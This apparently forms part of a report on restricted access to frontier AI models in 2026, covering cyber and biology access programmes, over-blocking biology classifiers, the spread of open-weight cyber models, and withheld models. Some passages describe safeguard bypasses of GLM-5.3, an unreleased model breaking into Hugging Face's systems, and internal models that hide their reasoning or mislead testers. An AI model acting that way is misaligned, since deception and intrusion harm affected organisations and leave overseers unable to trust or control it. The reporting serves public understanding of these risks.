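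Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to develop them. For operators that can't install the tools themselves, Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work on site, perhaps through a national service programme. This is slow and expensive, but it supplies the skilled labour that credits and model access don't provide. They draw a comparison with COVID-19 lockdowns, which were useful only if governments used the time to produce and distribute vaccines.

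Some equipment will never get a patch because its maker has closed or no longer supports it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that CISA publish protective measures other than patching for each flaw it lists as being exploited. Operators could use that guidance without access to Mythos.

### Mythos for American public-sector teams

On 30 November Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate for sensitive American work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) explains that public-sector security teams can apply for access through the Cyber Verification Program. GovCloud is also the first place where approved customers can use Mythos on material covered by US arms export rules. American agencies got roughly what Indian officials had asked for in the spring, a model running on computers under their own country's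 control.

Anthropic's main example is the consulting firm Booz Allen, where one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, with code in 138 repositories, in 12 days. The firm, which sells such services to the government, says a larger team would otherwise have needed several months. The 12 days cover only the review, not the repairs.

The opening is too recent to have produced results. It should help large agencies that write their own software, because no outside supplier will fix that software for them. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) notes that staff who know a system still have to confirm each flaw and approve each repair, and that Anthropic advises managers to assign more people to this work. A federal department may be able to move staff from other work, but the small-town water company has only one person to assign.

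## September to December 2026: vetted access for biology researchers

Anthropic gave selected security teams Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it did not announce its first life science users until late August. Other biologists must use Anthropic's public models, which pass most laboratory research to a weaker model. OpenAI also limits its strongest biology models to approved organisations.

### What a biologist gets from Fable

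When Fable 5 went on sale in June, its safeguards sent almost every biology question to a weaker model, even a patient's question about a blood test. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier.

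Over the summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from and retrained it. In the company's tests, the 7 August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People can now use Fable to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study for an exam. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use Fable for their work.

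Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 85% more narrowly, as the drop in how often the safeguards interrupt harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Version 5.2 reduced biology blocks by about another 40%, according to Help Net Security. If both figures applied to the same requests, a user with 100 blocks in June would have had 15 in August and 9 in November. But a virologist who asks only about growing viruses might still have had 100 in both August and November.

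Neither figure shows how much research Fable blocks, because Anthropic, like OpenAI in 2025, counts blocking a dual-use research question as correct.

### Why the limits cover ordinary research

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In June, Anthropic said it was going further because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks.

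One of its tests used adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. Shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in these viruses, and predicting it is much easier than designing a dangerous virus, though both require the same kind of skill.

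Harmless and harmful projects also share many methods. To make a live vaccine, researchers have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

Some evidence suggests that people have sought AI help with risky work. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) summarises five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September. In one, a user affiliated with a military research institute asked Claude to draft a grant application for altering the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya to make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Claude refused, and the user tried to reach less restricted models through services that disguise a person's location. Other cases involved bird flu in mammals and the automated design of toxic venom peptides.

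Despite the headline, Leong does not describe a proven attempt to build a weapon. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names partly because exposure could damage legitimate research, and its claims met some scepticism, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. The cases are still a warning about vetting, because some of these scientists would probably have passed a check of their qualifications. The 2025 laboratory trial, by contrast, tested whether AI helps novices. A useful check also has to cover the project and who supervises it.

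### The Life Sciences Verification Program

In June Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers and keep the cyber ones. The Life Sciences Verification Program it launched is a little more cautious. Members use Mythos with separate biology safeguards designed for professional research and development, and all the other safeguards stay on. For example, a member could get help designing a drug but not writing an exploit.

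The programme is for life science professionals whose work the standard safeguards obstruct. It also loosens the biology safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, so ordinary customers evidently don't have access to those models' full biology capabilities either.

Anthropic developed the programme and enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. In its August and September announcements, Anthropic didn't say how many people joined or whether officials could reject an applicant. The government reviews new models under Executive Order 14409 only for cyber abilities, so its role in the biology programme presumably rests on a separate arrangement.

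Enrolment was slower than Anthropic expected. On 9 June it said some biomedical researchers would get access in the coming weeks. It announced the first participants on 27 August, 11 weeks later, though the model was unavailable for more than two of those weeks because of the export controls. When Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, only US organisations could get access. By the time version 5.2 came out in November, life scientists could apply for access.

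Anthropic had a commercial interest in these decisions. It has its own biology laboratory and plans to run early-stage drug programmes, and Business Standard reported that it bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. Its protein designers were using Mythos 5 by June, more than two months before it announced any outside participants. Anthropic says that it will work on diseases that drug companies neglect and that the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery, but it still decides which other drug developers may use Mythos 5.

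### OpenAI's Rosalind models

OpenAI has a separate family of models for life scientists. Its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first in April, for approved business customers in the United States. Eligible organisations elsewhere could apply from 11 September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and let only approved staff use the model.

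There are two levels of access, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out. Here they are next to Anthropic's programme:

| | Anthropic's programme | Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Rosalind 5.5 | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research; GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set of organisations |
| Intended work | Professional research and development | Reviewing literature, analysing data, planning experiments | Frontier biological research |
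| Safeguards | Looser for biology, unchanged elsewhere | Its own set, with stricter monitoring | Its own set, with less strict monitoring |
| Outside the United States | Not at first | Eligible organisations since September | Eligible organisations since September |

OpenAI monitors the weaker level more strictly, presumably because Research customers have passed an additional review. At both levels, customers may use the models only for internal work, not in products for other people. A small biotechnology company therefore can't benefit from Rosalind through a supplier's product, unlike a water company, which might benefit from Mythos that way.

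### How good are the restricted models?

The clearest results come from designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body. Finding a good one is the first step in developing many kinds of medicine. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source protein design tools and had two outside organisations test its designs in the laboratory. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%.

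To get ten designs that bind, a laboratory has to make and test roughly 67 to 100 at the typical hit rate, but only about 20 at a 50% rate. Testing fewer designs saves a small laboratory time and money. Hit rates vary widely by target, however, so another 12 targets could give a different figure.

Anthropic reports that Mythos's designs for three targets bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in competitions run by Adaptyv Bio, a protein-testing company. For one target, a protein of the deadly Nipah virus, the comparison covers only entries aimed at the same part of the protein. A competitor's design for a different part bound about as tightly as Mythos's best.

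In November OpenAI published results for a harder version of the task, which tested whether a general model could invent a protein's shape by reasoning and writing code, without the specialised programs that normally generate it. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, or 10.9%, bound to their targets. More than half of those 35 bound to IL-17A, an immune protein, and only one bound to TrkA, the hardest target.

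GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but a specialised model turned them into amino acid sequences, which specify how to make the proteins, and other models helped choose which candidates to test. GPT-6.2 did better when it started from existing antibodies. Of the 182 redesigned versions, 128 (70%) still bound.

GPT-6.2's 10.9% and Mythos's 50% don't show which model is better, because Mythos could use specialised design tools throughout and the targets differed. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported higher hit rates than GPT-6.2's. Some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI's best evidence against this is that GPT-6.2 proposed two very different sequences for the same new shape, and both showed signs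 of binding.

### Could a public model do the same work?

Publicly available models already have much of the skill. On Anthropic's 24-hour binder design test, Mythos 5.2 scores 85.1%, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scores 82.6%, and Mythos 5.1, the model behind the 50% result, scores 79.1%. Anthropic gives no score for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, the version most biologists can buy.

For this task, then, the safeguards limit a biologist outside the programme more than any lack of ability in the public models does. The disadvantage may be larger in other work. In June, Anthropic's scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had written them, and preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. But the scientists worked for the company that made the models, and a hypothesis that sounds good may still be wrong.

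OpenAI's first Rosalind model also had a limited lead over the public GPT-5.4, beating it on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of common research work. OpenAI also offers everyone a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

GPT-6.2, which produced the 35 binders, is on sale to the public, although OpenAI tested an earlier version. Its safeguards determine whether customers can repeat the experiment. OpenAI's 2025 rules on dual-use requests covered biological agents that can copy themselves, so they would not have covered a request to design a protein that blocks a cancer target. Anthropic's limits on Fable are broader and cover molecular design in general.

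Some benefits can also reach people without access. Mythos 5.1 made seven open-source biology models run up to 2.5 times as fast, which would cut the estimated computing cost of some analyses by 30–60%. Anthropic plans to publish the improved code, which any laboratory or attacker could then use.

### What blocked requests have cost

So far, the evidence of harm to research consists of complaints and the companies' admissions. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* describes many false positives after Fable's launch. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects. Neither source reports how many projects scientists delayed or abandoned.

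The companies could measure whether access speeds up research. Anthropic is admitting researchers gradually, so it could compare those who got Mythos early with similar applicants who had to wait, and record how long each group took to reach a working design. It would need to choose the order partly at random, because otherwise the strongest laboratories would probably get access first.

For most medicines, a few months' wait probably matters little. Developing a drug in the United States takes roughly 10 to 15 years from choosing a target to approval, most candidates fail in trials, and a laboratory without Mythos can carry on with other tools. A wait could matter far more in an outbreak, because 11 weeks is about a quarter of the time that the first COVID-19 vaccine took. Neither company's published terms describe a faster route for emergencies, which would be easy to add.

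### Students, small laboratories and researchers abroad

Students learning biology gained a lot from the August update, because most textbook questions now get through, but graduate students doing research gained much less. OpenAI's academic plan offers free places to laboratories at US universities, but the head of the laboratory or a designated lead has to apply, and approval covers only that laboratory. The plan also doesn't include the programming interface, which researchers need to run a model automatically on thousands of sequences.

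A university laboratory outside the United States can't join that plan. It needs a business agreement with OpenAI and must show that it has proper security and oversight, which is easier for a drug company than for a group of five people.

In August Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted places, and credits of up to $50,000 per project. Biologists and chemists who take these places can use only Opus models, although Anthropic's earlier credits had gone largely to biology.

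The Nipah result shows a drawback of limiting access by country. Most recent outbreaks of the virus have been in Bangladesh and India, but when Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 had designed strong binders for it, no laboratory in either country could use the model. The published design may help those laboratories, but they would have to ask someone with access to the model for another.

### Why mathematics and physics stay open

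Anthropic places no similar limit on most mathematicians and physicists. Help Net Security reports that the public Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. One result, which nobody can use to hurt anyone, is about how black holes form in very small theoretical universes. Fable 5.2 reached it by finishing a calculation from 2003 that had been too laborious for physicists.

Physics also has a dangerous area, nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's safety policy covers. But a physicist can study black holes without knowing how to build a bomb, so Anthropic can block one subject and allow the other. This is much harder in biology, because vaccine researchers and attackers need many of the same techniques. Hazard therefore explains most of the difference in AI access between the sciences.

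Anthropic at first restricted biology questions by subject, blocking those about blood tests along with those about viruses. The August update matched the restrictions more closely to the real hazard. The limit on free places still applies by discipline, with no exception for a botanist who studies how leaves grow.

Whether researchers need vetting also depends on who made the model. On the day of that update, *Science* published work in which researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design working viral genomes, as Park reported for the news site Forkast. Anyone can download Evo 2 without vetting, and further training can partly restore the viral abilities its makers tried to leave out.

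Cryptography is the hardest case for keeping mathematics open, because a fast way to break a common encryption method would expose bank payments and private messages. The nearest example so far is the flaw that Mythos Preview found in the encryption library wolfSSL. Anthropic could handle it as an ordinary software bug because the mistake was in one program's code. A weakness in an encryption method's mathematics would affect every program that used it, and replacing them all could take years.

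Fable's classifiers do not cover mathematics as such, so a request to look for a mathematical weakness in a cipher might get past them if it looked like ordinary number theory. If access depended only on hazard, looking for such weaknesses would need vetting as much as virology does.

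## April to December 2026: how long a restriction lasts before others catch up

Limits on who may use a model protect people only while attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by the company's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that comparable models arrived less than six months later, including one that anyone could download.

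A restriction can still work after a competitor catches up. By late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But OpenAI also vetted its users, so attackers gained little. The developer of an open-weight model can't vet who uses it, so how long a restriction lasts depends mainly on how far behind open-weight models are.

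### Three forecasts from June

On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models in the same class as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. That would be a lead of about 8 to 14 months, counted from the April announcement.

The next day Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated that China was three to six months behind. He told a panel in Washington that adversaries would have the technology within months whatever the United States did, Broadband Breakfast reported. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thought open models might be five to seven months behind, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

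Anthropic predicted when many companies would reach a fixed level, while Castro and Strait estimated the gap to the best American models, which keep improving.

AISI published its own measurements in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

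Open models were catching up sooner with any given closed model, but the best closed models may have been just as far ahead in skill as before. AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, but by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the older rate, a model six to ten months ahead would be 1.7 to 2.4 times as capable on AISI's measure. At the newer rate, a model four to seven months ahead would be 1.8 to 2.8 times as capable.

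### GLM-5.3 against the restricted models

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the model's files for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Organisations usually take longer than two weeks to install a patch, so the delay gave defenders little time to prepare.

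The table compares open models with leading closed ones. Irregular is a company that tests AI models for security risks.

| Test | Tester | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: confirming known flaws | Z.ai | Mythos 5: 83.8% | GLM-5.3: 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | Anthropic | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts |
| ExploitBench: overall score | Z.ai | Mythos 5: 78.0% | GLM-5.3: 54.4% |
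| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | Z.ai | Mythos 5: 247 | GLM-5.3: 130 |
| The Last Ones: simulated network attack | UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview (May version): 6 of 10 attempts | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 attempts |
| CyScenarioBench: scenarios finished at least once | Irregular | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 |

The two ExploitBench results seem to conflict because they use different measures and comparison models. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, from April. Z.ai used the overall score, which also gives credit for partial progress, and compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, from June. On this test, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview but was well behind Mythos 5. The difference between 50 and 56 exploits is small enough to be chance.

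Open models had improved quickly. In July the British and American testing institutes found that neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could fully exploit any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading American models managed 20 (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's failure as a sign that fears about open models may be exaggerated, but Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 have since weakened that argument.

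Mythos 5 also gained more from extra time. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 finished 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 finished 181. Tripling the time added 25 tasks for GLM-5.3 and 66 for Mythos 5.

The difference was largest on long attacks. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cautions that GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra took different versions of CyScenarioBench. But GLM-5.3's 3 of 13 is so far below GPT-6 Astra's 9 of 10 that the different versions probably don't explain the whole gap.

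### Known flaws and new ones

Most of these tests start with a flaw that somebody has already found. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says ExploitBench measures whether a model can build an exploit "given a vulnerability". CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. When its creators used it to look for new ones, they got 759 crashes, but people confirmed only nine as previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A high CyberGym score is therefore weak evidence that a model can search a large program and report real flaws without wasting the maintainers' time.

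Models may also have memorised the answers. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that Irregular examined runs in which GLM-5.3 had found flaws in open-source code, and that memorised code contributed to about 80% of these successes. The model may still have done some real analysis in those runs, but memorisation helps much less with a flaw that nobody has described or repaired.

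A test by the Israeli company A Security avoided this problem by planting flaws in newly made web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%. Each application had 14 flaws, so the difference is about one flaw. The models also received 100 leads, which saved them much of the search. The test did not include Mythos.

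Some headlines in June said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* shows that the comparison covered one type of flaw, which lets a user open other people's records. The security company Semgrep scored GLM-5.2 at about 39%, compared with 32–37% for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The result is useful to people who check web applications, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 is as good as Mythos at searching an operating system for flaws.

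Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Kumari (2026) describes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* how Anthropic's researchers also used the model to find unknown flaws in a browser, hardware drivers and network devices. Skilled people guided that work, so it is better evidence of what an expert attacker could do with the model than of what a beginner could. A fair comparison with Mythos would give both models the same large programs and budget, with no hints, and count the flaws that maintainers confirm.

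### How much time defenders got

If GLM-5.3 counts as comparable to Mythos Preview, the first Glasswing members had a lead of nearly five months, from 7 April to the end of August. Those that joined on 2 June had less than three months. Defenders who had to wait for Anthropic to open applications on 6 October got Mythos about five weeks after attackers could download GLM-5.3. By then Anthropic was offering a stronger version of Mythos, and some of these defenders had already been using OpenAI's programme.

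Experts disagree on whether GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview. The US testing institute, CAISI, put it about four months behind the leading American models, roughly level with those of April, when Mythos Preview came out. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, compares it with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in publicizing the dangers of open models, but Z.ai made similar claims about its model's skill.

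Much of the disagreement arises because groups measure different abilities. Mythos Preview's lead in writing browser exploits had almost disappeared after five months, but open models were probably still behind in long attacks on networks in October.

Castro's forecast of three to six months was close to CAISI's later estimate. The first open competitor arrived sooner than Anthropic had forecast, although that forecast was about "many" companies and the period it gave began only on 2 December. GPT-5.6 Sol had also nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by late June, according to OpenAI.

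Five months is short compared with the time repairs take. If Glasswing's members kept fixing very roughly 2% to 4% of their flaws each month, they would fix about 10% to 18% in that time. The share could be higher among the most dangerous flaws, which a sensible defender would fix first.

### How distillation shortens the lead

Distillation lets a company avoid repeating some of the research behind a competitor's model. Chinese developers have used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. In September, the National Security Agency and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms.

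A distilled model learns mainly from the answers the original gives. Fable passes most advanced cyber requests to a weaker model, so copying its answers should teach programming better than exploit writing. This could explain why Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits, but Moonshot may simply have done less security training. Blocking cyber answers also protects only partially, because Mythos Preview's skill at exploits came from general improvements in programming and reasoning.

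A White House memo in April said that distilled models could look comparable on selected tests but did not match the original's full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that this was no longer consistently true, using the cyber abilities of GLM-5.1 as its main example. Developers can also add skills after copying a model. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai created extra training data and practice tasks. Stopping distillation would probably slow such companies, but they could still improve their models through their own training.

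Developers can verify customers, limit how much each one uses, and look for groups of accounts that send similar patterns of requests. Someone who spreads requests across several AI companies is harder to spot, since each company sees only part of the activity. The leading American developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so they can work together on such threats. The Manhattan Institute recommends granting it only if they regularly publish capable open-weight models that pass independent risk tests. Defenders would then have more American models to run themselves, but developers couldn't withdraw these capable models once they were released.

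### Stolen access, stolen files and independent discovery

A trusted access programme becomes harder to protect as it grows. As an invented example, suppose 200 organisations each give 20 employees access, and each login has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given month. On average, four logins would be stolen each month, and the chance of at least one theft in a given month would be about 98%. A dishonest employee could also misuse their own login.

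The developer can limit the damage by closing the account once it notices the theft. Until then, the thief's requests still pass through the developer's monitoring and any classifiers that apply to that customer.

Theft of the model's files would be much worse, because the thief could run the model without monitoring and the developer could never revoke access. But a government that stole the files might keep them secret to preserve its own advantage. Defenders would then lose their lead over that government but keep it over most criminals. If the thief published the files, everyone would have the model at once.

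Others can also find a particular flaw before they have a model as capable as the restricted one. Axios noted in June that researchers not using such models could already find many of the bugs that Mythos was finding. Calif and Wiz later found the PHP flaws independently of each other, and neither used Mythos.

In a 2026 rapid expert consultation, the National Academies judged that controlled access, limits on distributing models and export controls on AI hardware might slow the spread of offensive abilities but were "unlikely to be durable", and the events of that summer support this view. The consultation was a short study that was not meant to include formal findings or recommendations.

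The same consultation found no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities. Without one, a government may not notice when a restriction has stopped working. Attackers may have been using an open model for weeks before officials agree that it is comparable to the restricted one.

### Export controls after publication

Export controls can't take back copies of a published model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work at the right chokepoints, such as the decision to publish. The US government could try to stop an American company from publishing a model's files, although it might face a free-speech challenge like the one over encryption code. It has no such power over the Chinese company Z.ai. China does, but its draft controls are lenient towards open-source releases.

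Controls on advanced chips could slow the training of the next model. Pukar Hamal of SecurityPal AI told Axios that China lacked the chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. A Chinese company has since come close to the frontier in some cyber skills with GLM-5.3, though it might have come closer with more chips.

Chip controls do much less to stop people from using a model that is already public. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the older Claude models. A criminal could pay for such an attempt with a stolen credit card. A government could forbid cloud companies in its country from hosting a public model, but this would mostly affect customers who obey the law.

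### Open models in defenders' hands

An open model also helps defenders whom the restricted programmes have rejected or not yet reached. AISI points out that the provider can't change or withdraw it. Foreign defenders have particular reason to value this after the American export order of June. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July is the clearest example of an open model helping when closed ones refused.

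Open models can also attract users by costing less, but the savings vary. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. These figures leave out several parts of a full scan. DeepSeek also reported findings outside its assigned task more often than the other models. That would not bother an attacker, but it could lead a tester to attack a system without permission.

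The consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and found that three wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government, according to the Manhattan Institute. A defender can reduce this risk by using such a model to find flaws and having another model or a person write and check the repairs.

Attackers get the same model with few obstacles. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. These techniques did not work on Claude models with safeguards.

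According to Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the files. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The evidence suggests that publishing a capable model does not immediately cause a disaster, but it is limited because a month is a short time and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

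### Models that may never be released

The strictest option is to let nobody outside the company use a model. Mills (2026) reports, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

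Part of their concern is about how the models themselves behave, rather than about criminals using Mythos. The sources said the strongest models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations of it. Vetting customers does not help if the danger comes from the model itself.

Such a model can also cause harm before its release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased. Anthropic separately found four incidents in which a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. The models were running without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it might slow down or hold back even at a commercial cost. OpenAI said it had adopted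 new safety requirements that could delay releases.

Withholding a model entirely does not stop other companies from catching up. If they catch up within four to seven months, as open models have recently done, defenders who never used the withheld model will have had no lead time. Withholding makes more sense when the developer can't control the model, because giving it to defenders could also be dangerous.

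A company can still share some of what a withheld model produces. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can use the proof without having the model. Some people Mills interviewed suggested offering products for science and business that share a model's results without giving access to it. For cybersecurity, the company could search important software itself and send fixes to the maintainers. It would need to control the model well enough to do this safely, and many maintainers already have more reports than they can check.
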